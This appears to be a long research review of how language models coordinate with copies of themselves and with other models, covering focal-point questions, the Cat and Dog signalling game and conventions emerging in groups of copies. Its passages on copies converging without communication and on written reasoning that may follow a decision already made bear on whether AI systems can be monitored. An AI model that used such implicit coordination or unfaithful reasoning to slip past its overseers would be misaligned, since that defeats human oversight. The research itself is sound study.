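Copies changed their answers in the right direction in both strategic conditions, so some of their agreement is strategic. But a reward for matching raised the match rate by similar amounts for people (17 points), copies (14) and different models (16). The match rate for copies was 41 points higher than for people when both were trying to match, and 44 points higher when neither was. On these figures, the models already had their advantage over people when no partner was mentioned.

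Copies had less room to improve, however. They gained a third of the 42 points still available to them, while people gained a fifth of the 86 available to them. The gain for different models is also informative, because two different models cannot match just by each repeating a favourite answer that only its own weights produce.

Pairs of models that agreed more by default also agreed more in both other conditions, so strong default agreement helps models when they have to match and hurts them when they have to differ. Before collecting the data, Ballestero and colleagues registered their main prediction that models would do better than people at matching and worse at differing, and the results supported both parts.

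### Differences between models

The average for copies combines models that behave very differently. The table shows how often copies of seven of the 16 models agreed.

| Model | Just answer | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
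| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Copies of 12 of the 16 models agreed more often when they had a reason to match than by default. Copies of three models agreed less often, and one model's rate stayed the same. The agreement rate doubled for DeepSeek-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained to reason in writing.

Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the instructions. Its copies matched 93 percent of the time even when matching lost them the reward. If the experiment had included only the matching condition, Gemma would have ranked as the best coordinator of the 16 models, although nothing in its answers suggests that it considered a partner.

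Claude Sonnet 4 did respond to incentives, since agreement among its copies fell to 0.26 in the differing condition, but trying to match made them agree less. When simply asked to answer, it wrote no reasoning and gave an average of 1.6 different answers per question across 50 runs. In the matching condition, it reasoned first and gave an average of 2.1. One plausible explanation is that reasoning produced a second answer that seemed as good as the habitual one, and runs split between the two.

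Ballestero and colleagues class ten of the models as reasoning models. On average, a reward for matching raised agreement by about 19 percentage points in these ten, from a starting rate of 51 percent, and by about 6 points in the other six, from 70 percent. The five models that gained most are all reasoning models. This fits the idea that reasoning produces strategic agreement, but the reasoning models also had more room to improve, and they differ from the other six in many ways besides reasoning.

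Written reasoning helps only some models to match. *Research update*, a newsletter post about coordination between instances of a model, reports tests of Llama models of several sizes. Reasoning step by step began to help rather than hurt coordination at about 70 billion parameters, but models that reasoned did better than the control condition only at about 405 billion. The threshold cannot be general, since DeepSeek-8B gained 12 points in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, though that model had special training in reasoning.

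### How much of the matching is default agreement?

Copies matched on average 58 percent of the time by default and 72 percent with a reward. As a rough estimate, default agreement therefore seems to make up 58/72, or about 81 percent, of their matching when rewarded.

However, the prompts in the matching and differing conditions also included an instruction to "think thoroughly" before answering, which the default prompt lacked. Ballestero and colleagues therefore repeated the default condition with that instruction added, using the 14 models that were still available. Copies agreed 45 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same models without the instruction. With a reward for matching, these models agreed about 73 percent of the time. Default agreement with the instruction is therefore about 62 percent (45/73) of the agreement with the reward, and the gain from the reward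 is 28 points instead of 16.

The extra sentence also lowered agreement between different models, from 35 to 26 percent. This is unexpected, because reasoning made answers more conventional in Parikh's census. But Parikh switched reasoning on or off, whereas eight of these 14 models already reasoned in writing without the extra sentence. Some models may have taken an instruction to think hard about naming a colour as a request for something less obvious than blue.

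Even the second baseline differs from the matching condition in more than the reward. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 11 sentences of reasoning per answer by default, 17 when told to think thoroughly and 68 when it had to match. Longer reasoning could change the answer whether or not it concerns a partner. A stricter control would give models a problem that prompts equally long reasoning but involves no partner.

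The figures of 81 and 62 percent don't measure the share of matching that default agreement causes. The same division gives 50 percent for DeepSeek-70B, 100 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and a share can't exceed 100 percent. A reward often changes which answer the models give, so it replaces the default matches, whereas the division assumes that it keeps them and adds new ones. The table shows the most common answer to eight of the questions, pooled across all 16 models.

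| Question | Just answer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) |
| Geometric shape | triangle (38%) | circle (63%) |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) |
| Character trait | empathy (28%) | honesty (57%) |
| Colour | blue (78%) | blue (82%) |
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (92%) | Toyota (98%) |
| Athlete | LeBron James (68%) | LeBron James (37%) |

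The number 1 made up 5.8 percent of the answers by default, behind 7, 42 and 5, and 78.8 percent with a reward for matching. Two answers drawn from the pool would match about 27 percent of the time by default and 64 percent with the reward. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a default share of about 41 percent. But more than 95 percent of the rewarded matches are on the number 1, and two default answers would both be 1 only 0.3 percent of the time.

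A more careful count attributes matches to default agreement only when they fall on the same number in both conditions. For each number, it takes the smaller of the match probabilities in the two conditions. These add up to 2.6 percent, or about 4 percent of the rewarded matches. So when matching on a number was rewarded, the models almost entirely abandoned their default answers and agreed on different ones.

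The question about car manufacturers showed the opposite pattern. Two answers drawn from the pool would both be Toyota 85 percent of the time by default and 96 percent with the reward, so most of the matching occurred without it. No single percentage describes both questions well, and the average across the 12 questions depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose.

For athletes, a reward for matching reduced agreement among answers pooled across models. Most answers were LeBron James by default, but with the reward they were split between him, Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan. The chance that two pooled answers matched fell from about 49 to 29 percent. Copies of the same model may still have matched more often with the reward, if each model settled on its own athlete. The drop does show that several athletes can each seem the obvious choice when models try to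 match.

People also changed their answers when they had to match, but not always to the same answers as the models. The month they chose most often was April by default (12 percent) and November when they had to match (36 percent). Ballestero and colleagues had recruited them on 24 November. The models' prompts gave no date, and the models chose January most often when they had to match (51 percent).

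Ballestero and colleagues tested no base models, so the shares also don't show how much of the default agreement of 45 or 58 percent comes from preferences learned in pretraining and how much comes from narrowing in post-training.

Post-training also contributes to strategic agreement, because it teaches a model to follow an instruction to match and teaches reasoning models to reason at length before answering. Post-training could therefore still matter a lot even if a large share of agreement is strategic. Researchers could measure its contribution to each kind of agreement by running the three conditions on every published checkpoint of an open model such as OLMo 3.

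### What the written reasoning can show

Ballestero and colleagues also analysed the text the models wrote before answering. In one analysis, they picked out the 227,907 sentences that contained words such as "obvious", "rare" or "random". They then compared each sentence's embedding with those of example sentences about choosing or avoiding an obvious, obscure or random answer. Most sentences in the default condition favoured an obvious answer, and even more did so in the matching condition. In the differing condition, most were about obscure answers.

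This method is much better at telling matching from differing than at telling deliberate matching from default answers. A reason like "Paris is the most common choice" favours an obvious answer whether the model is taking its partner into account or just giving an easy reply.

To address this problem, the second analysis had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each full text, without being told the condition, and name its main strategy. In the default condition, it usually found either no strategy or primary salience. In the matching condition, it usually found secondary salience, a guess about the partner's first thought, or Schelling salience, a search for a shared solution. The share of texts it assigned to such strategies rose by 68 percentage points, while the agreement rate rose by only 14.

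The texts may have changed more than the choices because reasoning about a partner often confirmed the default answer. Another possible explanation is that the matching prompt mentions a partner and a reward, so any text discussing the task would probably mention them even if they had no effect on the choice. The classification cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Agreement can rise without visible reasoning. In 600 answers under the matching condition, GPT-4o wrote no reasoning, yet its agreement rose from 54 to 74 percent. Either GPT-4o took account of the reward without writing about it, or some other change in the prompt's wording raised the rate. *Research update*, however, found that GPT-4o without written reasoning coordinated only marginally better than in the control condition, and the difference was not statistically significant.

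Direct evidence also suggests that a model may settle on a choice before it writes its reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal state with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the internal state toward the other decision, the choice flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

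*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for final answers. A simple classifier could again identify the answer before the reasoning began. Pushing the model's internal state along the classifier's direction shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

These experiments did not involve coordination games, so they only show that written reasoning can come after a decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a test that would apply here. Reasoning is necessary for an answer if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning that fails this test may still correlate strongly with the answer, because the model can work out both from the prompt. In the city question, researchers could replace "the other model will probably say Paris" with the same sentence about Rome and see whether the final answer changes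 to Rome. Ballestero and colleagues cite earlier work by Fish and colleagues that linked models' written thoughts to their actions in another setting, but they did not run such a test on their own data.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model can name a city without any reasoning, so this evidence gives little reason to trust what it writes in the default condition. Finding a number that another model would also choose may take more reasoning, so the written reasoning may be more faithful there.

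A model that decides early could still have taken its partner into account while processing the prompt, which describes the partner, and written the explanation afterwards. Answers that change when the reward appears are therefore better evidence of strategic agreement than the written reasoning, though they reveal less about how the model reached them.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

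In the main experiment, the prompt described the partner only as another LLM. A model that knows its partner is a copy needs only to predict what it would do itself. To test whether models use this information, Ballestero and colleagues changed the partner to a person "using an identical copy of you". In another version, the prompt described the partner only as another person.

| Partner in the prompt | Change in agreement when matching | Change in agreement when differing |
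|---|---|---|
| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Another person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

The changes are relative to the prompt in which the partner was another LLM, and they control for differences between models and questions. Telling models that their partner was a copy helped in both conditions, as the researchers had predicted, but the effect was tiny, and copies still failed to match in more than a quarter of cases. When the partner was another person, the gain of 0.9 points was not statistically significant.

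The written reasoning changed much more than the choices did. In the matching condition, the reasoning shifted sharply from secondary to Schelling salience. Gemini 2.5 Flash also classified many of the texts as describing the partner as a copy. The models had therefore processed the information, but it hardly affected their success.

The information may have been of little use because models already chose the answer they considered most obvious, which is the best choice against many kinds of partner. In that case, a small effect does not show that they ignored the partner. It is still evidence against explaining the 72 percent by reasoning that starts from "my partner is identical to me", since models did almost as well without that premise.

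### Personas, temperature and lists

Copies in the main experiment received identical prompts. To give them different ones, Ballestero and colleagues wrote 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. The models then answered as these personas, for example as a 31-year-old teacher. With personas, copies agreed at rates closer to those of people in every condition, but they still did much better than people at matching and much worse at differing.

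Personas did not help different models give different answers when they had to, and made it harder for them to match. One reason may be that two different models already have different answer distributions, so a persona adds little useful variety and removes some common ground. The matching prompt in this test also described the partner as another person, to avoid contradicting the persona.

At every temperature setting, rewarding copies for matching raised their agreement and rewarding them for differing lowered it, so random sampling does not explain the response to incentives. This test excluded six models, mostly because they produced unintelligible text at extreme settings or did not allow them. For pairs of different models, lowering the temperature from the default to the minimum made no significant difference to matching. Making each model more consistent helps little when the two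 models consistently prefer different answers.

Agreement could also be high because a model knows few valid answers, or cannot choose among them at random. The researchers asked 14 models to list 100 answers to each question, or all the months and letters for the two questions about those. Most lists contained more than 90 valid answers when the question had that many. But in 50 runs of the default condition, a model gave about five different answers on average, so a shortage of answers does not explain the high default agreement.

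Next, each model received its own list and instructions to choose one item at random. Copies agreed 12 percent of the time and different models 3 percent, compared with 26 and 8 percent when the same models were rewarded for differing. Even choices from identical lists would have matched about 2 percent of the time, so the copies' choices were still far from random. But telling copies to list and then choose produced more variety than rewarding them for differing.

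When one copy chose from its list and the other answered in the differing condition, they matched only 4 percent of the time. They matched less often than two copies that both used lists because their different instructions gave them different distributions of answers. A copy that chooses an obscure answer on purpose may match a partner that does the same, but it rarely matches an answer that its partner draws from a long list.

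### Shared bias or real coordination?

A smaller experiment on LessWrong, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, led to an argument over whether models really coordinate. It gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It told each model that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for every model whose answer exactly matched its own. The prompts ranged from "A capital in Europe" to "A surprising word".

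The average score per prompt ranged from 1.64 for Gemini to 1.84 for GPT-5, out of 4. Overall, pairs of models matched in 322 of 750 comparisons, or 43 percent. This is somewhat below the 52 percent that Ballestero and colleagues found for different models, but the questions were less uniform and the LessWrong experiment did not merge different forms of the same answer.

All five models answered 7 for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" for a minor lake. Four chose Springfield as a minor town in the United States, and four gave the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase. Other prompts produced little agreement. Grok named itself when asked for an AI model, and it answered "llama" for an animal while the others answered "dog" or "cat". The prompt "A rich man" produced replies such as "and a poor man" and "nothing", which led one reader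 to suspect that the models had not understood the task.

Another commenter argued that the models agreed because they had absorbed the same patterns from training data, not because they were thinking about each other, and that the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter disagreed and quoted Claude's reasoning about the prompt "An island". Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "schelling point answer", a term that the prompt did not contain. The experimenter added that it would be interesting to run the same prompts without mentioning scoring or matching, as a baseline.

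The commenter was right about the design. Ansari found that models usually favour 7 when picking a number from 1 to 10 without a partner, so five identical answers of 7 are not evidence of coordination. Without the baseline, we can't tell how often the models would have answered "pond" anyway, though it seems like better evidence because it is an odd way to complete the phrase. Claude's reasoning shows that it recognised the game, but is open to the same doubts as any other written reasoning.

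Shared bias does not fully explain agreement among models in general, though. The study by Ballestero and colleagues includes the missing baseline, and agreement between different models rose from 36 to 52 percent when they had a reason to match. The most common positive number also changed from 7 to 1, which is especially hard to explain by a bias that works the same way with and without a partner.

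Together, the two experiments suggest that models trying to match keep their default favourite when it is far more popular than the alternatives. Between 1 and 10, 7 is by far the most popular default, and five models trying to match all chose it. When any positive number was allowed, 7 and 42 were almost equally popular by default, and models trying to match mostly chose 1. A model that weighs how likely each option is to produce a match would behave this way. The evidence is weak because the experiments used different models and prompts.

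### Could models be repeating what they have read?

A model could also react to a reward for matching because it has read about such games. For example, many texts repeat Schelling's finding that people trying to name the same number often choose 1. A model that recognises the puzzle can give this published answer without reasoning about its partner. Its answer would still change when the reward is offered, so it would count as strategic agreement.

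The other answers do not look like a simple copy of human behaviour. When people in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues had to name the same letter, 73 percent chose A. Half of the models' answers were E, the most common letter in English text, and 46 percent were A. When people had to name the same number, they most often chose 2 (33 percent), followed by 1 (22 percent). Models may have learned general advice about focal points from their training text, such as choosing whatever is first or most frequent, and applied it to questions whose answers were not in that text.

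The same question arose in a dispute over a different coordination game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired copies at random from a group. Each copy in a pair chose from a short list of options, such as the letters F and J, and gained 100 points if the two choices matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had access only to the history of its own rounds, yet whole groups eventually settled on one option.

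Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the copies might be reproducing research findings from their training data. They showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it, but they predicted how the game would end less reliably. They concluded that choices alone cannot show whether a group of models forms a convention or repeats what groups are known to do. They doubted that disguising the options would help, since a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

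In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers mainly argue that knowing the game does not help a copy choose between F and J, because both have the same payoff. They also asked each model they tested whether it faced one opponent or a whole population, and every model answered one opponent. If each copy had kept making its first successful choice, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different options and the group would not have reached a consensus.

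Groups of copies also abandoned an established option when a few members kept choosing another. A copy that follows the rule "repeat what worked" should have stayed with the old one. Flint Ashery and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies responded to what happened in the game. The switch rules out a fixed script, but not knowledge from training data, since a model can use what it has read about coordination and still adapt to its partners.

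Their main argument doesn't apply to the questions about numbers and cities, because "name a positive number" has had a published solution since 1960, while F and J have none. A rise in matching on such a question can come from reasoning about the partner, from a general rule about what stands out, or from memory of the answer, and comparing the three conditions doesn't show which.

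## Coordination when no option stands out

Copies trying to match on a number or a city can look for the answer that everyone would find obvious, but some games have no such answer. Suppose two players each choose F or J and earn a point if they match. Swapping the letters throughout the rules produces the same game, so any argument for F is an equally good argument for J. "Always choose F" works if both players follow it, but it is an arbitrary convention that players who have never met cannot work out from the rules.

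Aharon and colleagues describe the general case in terms of swaps that leave a game unchanged. Two options belong to the same class if such a swap can exchange them, and the rules give a player no reason to prefer one member of a class to another. For example, if five identical levers stand in a row that each player may see from either side, the two end levers form one class, the levers next to them form another, and the middle lever is alone in a third, so it can serve as a focal point. If the levers lie in a heap, all five belong to the same class, and two players who choose independently match one time in five, whatever method they use.

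The rules fix these classes, but a language model also responds to labels, and it can strongly prefer an option that is neutral to people. If a model always chooses J, its copies always match, even though J has no advantage over F. Experimenters therefore have to measure neutrality separately for each model. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that models overwhelmingly chose A when given the whole alphabet. Given ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable preference, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still favoured some letters. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 chose Q in 49.2 percent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin.

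### Short lists with a weak focal point

Many everyday choices lie between "name a city" and a choice of F or J. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on short lists of options in which people often find a focal point, though not always an obvious one. The questions come from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Like the human participants, the models had to pick any option, guess a partner's choice, or coordinate with a partner. They answered each question 30 times in each of three random orders of the list. The scores correct for the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5.

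The main comparison pooled seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. These models matched more often than people when they only had to pick, but their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions.

Models from a single family matched more often than the mixed group because their answers varied less. The table pools three Llama models and two Qwen models.

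| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat models from one family at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. Their averages do not support this for Llama, which did better than people on both tasks. The claim may hold for OpenAI's models, which the table leaves out.

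People gained 0.73 points in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to coordinate instead of just picking, while the two model families gained only 0.15 to 0.29. As with the open-ended questions, most of the models' agreement was already present when they were just picking.

The order of the list may account for some of that default agreement, because models often chose the first option. Suppose a model always does this on a list of five, and each of the three orders begins with a different option. Two of its runs match whenever they use the same order, which gives a score of about 1.6 even though the model has no favourite among the options. Copies that each received the list in a fresh random order would score only 1.

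The gaps between people and models were largest on three Nottingham questions. When the options were five times of the week, most people who had to match chose Saturday night, while models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida and models mostly chose whichever was listed first. After a hint to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and their coordination score rose to 2.86, compared with 2.88 for people. On a question about prizes, people who had to coordinate agreed on money and scored 4.33. Models scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they only had to pick an answer.

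Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option. Reasoning can also lead models to focal points that other players would miss. Given a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people who had to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied games in which players have to recognise that they share no convention. Their main example is Cat and Dog. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Before Bob moves, Alice does one of four things:

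- She ends the game for 1 point.
- She removes the wall at a cost of 5 points, so that Bob can see the animal.
- She turns on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- She leaves the light off, which is also free.

Bob can decline to guess, in which case the pair earns half a point.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Signalling with the light could earn 10, but only if both players take it to mean the same animal. If they share a convention with probability q, and Bob guesses according to his own, the pair earns on average

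10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, so without further information q is 0.5 and a signal has an average payoff of 0. Alice should therefore remove the wall.

Copies can pass the threshold if they have a strong enough habit. Suppose each copy, in either role, takes "on" to mean cat with probability c and dog otherwise. The probability q that two copies share a convention is then the agreement rate, c² + (1 − c)². It exceeds 0.75 only if c is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. Even an 80 percent preference is too weak, since it gives q = 0.68 and an average of 3.6 points.

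Gemini 3 Pro could coordinate with itself because it had a consistent habit of using "on" for the cat. In its written reasoning, it noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and then adopted the convention it considered usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob in the same game, called the opposite convention natural, and the pair failed. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 points they could have had for certain.

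Hayler and colleagues tested what each model does in each role by putting it in the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw. Copies that all do this agree on the action, but Bob learns nothing from the light. Grok averaged −0.75 points when it played with itself, close to the zero that blind guessing would give. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. They removed the wall when playing Alice and declined to guess from a signal when playing Bob.

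### Telling players that they are copies

Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model, although a model with a stable habit could use this information to earn the full 10 points. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time by default. After being told, it did so only about 5 percent of the time, but it turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall more than 95 percent of the time when they saw a dog to doing so about half the time. Models playing Bob guessed more often instead of declining.

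These choices make sense only if copies with the same weights also share a convention, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee that. Alice and Bob receive different prompts, so a copy may favour one convention as Alice and another as Bob. Being told that they shared weights hardly mattered when models answered Ballestero and colleagues' open-ended questions, because they could fall back on obvious answers. In Cat and Dog, it led them to give up a safe payoff and rely on a convention they did not have.

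Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that play both roles. Pairing two programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions tests whether it chooses the same convention again. Pairing a program with itself tests only whether the model used one convention throughout that program. The table gives average points per game.

| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
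|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reliably chose the same convention again. Each figure for two programs by the same model comes from just three pairs, so the ranking of the other three models means little. Hayler and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, but note that most leading models vary slightly even then. If a model has no real preference between two conventions, this variation may be enough to change which one it chooses.

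GPT-5.2 used a stable convention when it wrote programs, but its signals carried almost no information when it played directly. A habit that makes copies coordinate in one format may therefore be missing in another.

### Changing the labels

The words "on" and "off" suggest several conventions. Many programs listed the options in order and paired the cat with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

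Hayler and colleagues tested how much such details matter by changing the game's wording but not its payoffs. When Alice chose between a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point, and even more often when the rules were in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

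Reacting to labels can be reasonable, since new words could make one convention more obvious to both players. But that would not explain why some models became more cautious and others less cautious after the same change.

In another game, a version of the card game Tiny Hanabi, labels provided the focal point that the payoffs lacked. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. Two opposite codes each earn 10 points if both players use the same one, and a safe move earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points because nearly all of them used A for 1 and C for 2. In the original version of the game, only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10 points. Some programs still followed the alphabet, others followed the payoffs, and the average fell to 6.5. Options with equal payoffs may therefore still differ in salience, which helps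 or hurts coordination depending on what else the players notice.

### Newer models and more reasoning

More reasoning made some models worse at Cat and Dog and others better. For two smaller models, the table shows the average score when each played with itself. For three newer and larger models, it shows how often Alice removed the wall.

| Model | Measure | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
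|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Points | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Points | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wall removed | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Wall removed | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | Wall removed | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5 mini scored lower with more reasoning. Hayler and colleagues report that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would use it. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores are too uncertain to show a trend. Claude Opus 5 scored much higher with more reasoning, and at high effort it removed the wall in most cases.

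Newer models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro did improve on its predecessor, which had depended on a habit that worked only with copies of itself. The newer model earned exactly 5 points in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time.

Reasoning still seems to improve some models' choices. When Hayler and colleagues switched it off in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both made much worse choices. But an unfamiliar kind of prompt may explain part of the drop, as with the Think models that Karouzos and colleagues tested.

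A short instruction to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that models could replace with an equivalent, had a more consistent effect than extra reasoning. With this instruction, every pair among four recent models earned exactly 5 points in Cat and Dog. The models could therefore carry out the safe strategy but had often failed to recognise that they needed it. Giving models examples of good play from three other games instead of the instruction did not produce reliable coordination.

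### Failures in seven of nine tasks

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played nine tasks with copies of themselves, and Hayler and colleagues found high failure rates in seven. The researchers required nearly perfect reliability because the tasks were so simple, so the rates they called high vary widely. Grok failed in 53 percent of Cat and Dog games but only 4 percent of games in a ten-round version. The two tasks without frequent failures were a narrow tunnel, where one player has to let the other through first, and a game with five identical levers.

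The lever game removes salience most thoroughly because each copy sees the levers under its own random numbering, so "lever 3" may be a different lever for each player. The pair earns a point for every match over ten rounds. Grok averaged 6.1 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2. A pair that chose at random until its first match, and then stayed with that lever, would average 6.4. If each player kept to one number for all ten rounds, the pair would match in every round or in none and average only 2 points.

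Hayler and colleagues counted a lever game as a failure only if the players never matched, so the 2 percent failure rate reflects an easy standard. The scores are more informative and suggest that the copies used their earlier results. A fixed habit, which helped Gemini with Cat and Dog, would have been useless here.

### How repetition creates a convention

Models can build a convention through repeated play even when training did not supply one, because after a first guess, right or wrong, each player has evidence about what the other takes a signal to mean. The ten-round version of Cat and Dog replaces the animals with coloured levers and the light with shapes. Revealing the correct lever every time earns 50 points, and perfect signalling earns 100. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. In this version, the instruction against arbitrary conventions lowered both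 models' scores to 50, because they kept choosing the safe option of revealing the lever instead of building a convention.

Ashery and colleagues studied the same process in groups, using the naming game from their dispute with Barrie and Törnberg. In the main version, 24 copies chose among ten letters. Each copy's prompt covered only its last five interactions, and the order of the letters changed every time.

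At first, most pairs failed to match. With three of the four models tested, whole groups had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 copies also reached a consensus, as did groups choosing among 26 options.

A version with only Q and M shows how this happens. After a match, a copy of Llama 3.1 repeated its letter in the next interaction 99.4 percent of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3 percent of the time. Once a letter gets ahead by chance, copies that use it match more often, so more of them keep it. If the two letters were interchangeable, each would win about half the time across many groups.

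Llama 3.1 had no measurable preference between Q and M on its first choice, but it treated the letters differently in later interactions. Copies that played Q against a partner's M, then switched to M and met a partner playing Q, returned to Q in 45 percent of cases. With the letters reversed, copies returned to M in 85 percent of cases. Averaged over the eight main histories, copies chose M 56 percent of the time in their third interaction. They then met M more often in successful rounds, which further reinforced the choice of M.

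A model can therefore be neutral between two options when it has no history but favour one after certain experiences. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, which testing isolated answers would not detect.

The same bias affects what share of copies must keep using the rival letter before the group abandons its convention. The share ranged from about 2 percent in Llama 3, or one copy in 48, to 67 percent in Llama 2. It took more copies to overturn the letter that groups tended to adopt. In Llama 3.1, groups that started with a consensus on Q switched to M even when no copies were committed to M.

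### When a group departs from its members' preference

A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), tested how these biases change with group size. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a model gives to two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. They then simulated groups by drawing from these probabilities, which made much larger groups practical, and checked that the results closely matched those of direct runs.

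The simulations covered four chat models and 11 pairs of words. Some groups of 24 copies amplified their members' first preference, some developed a preference that single copies did not have, and some settled on the word that single copies favoured less. Single copies of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi copies favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies favoured "his".

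The word a group settles on can even depend on the group's size. Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For every model and word pair, one word won more often as groups grew. Beyond a certain size, which varied from two copies to about 10,000, that word won whenever a group reached a consensus. A few large Llama groups did not settle on either word.

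Separate groups of copies also become more likely to adopt the same convention as group size increases. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6 percent at the smallest of four sizes to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 percent at the larger ones. Two groups of the smallest size would therefore agree about 53 percent of the time, and two of the largest practically always, even though the groups never interact.

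The preprint of the study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), gives an equation for very large groups. Let x_k be the share of copies with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that a copy with history i ends up with history k after meeting a copy with history j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

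The first term represents copies that leave history k when they play again, and the sum represents copies that arrive at it. Full agreement on either word, once reached, does not change. For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the stronger word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable and a group that starts with no history moves toward the stronger word. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can still lead to agreement on the weaker word.

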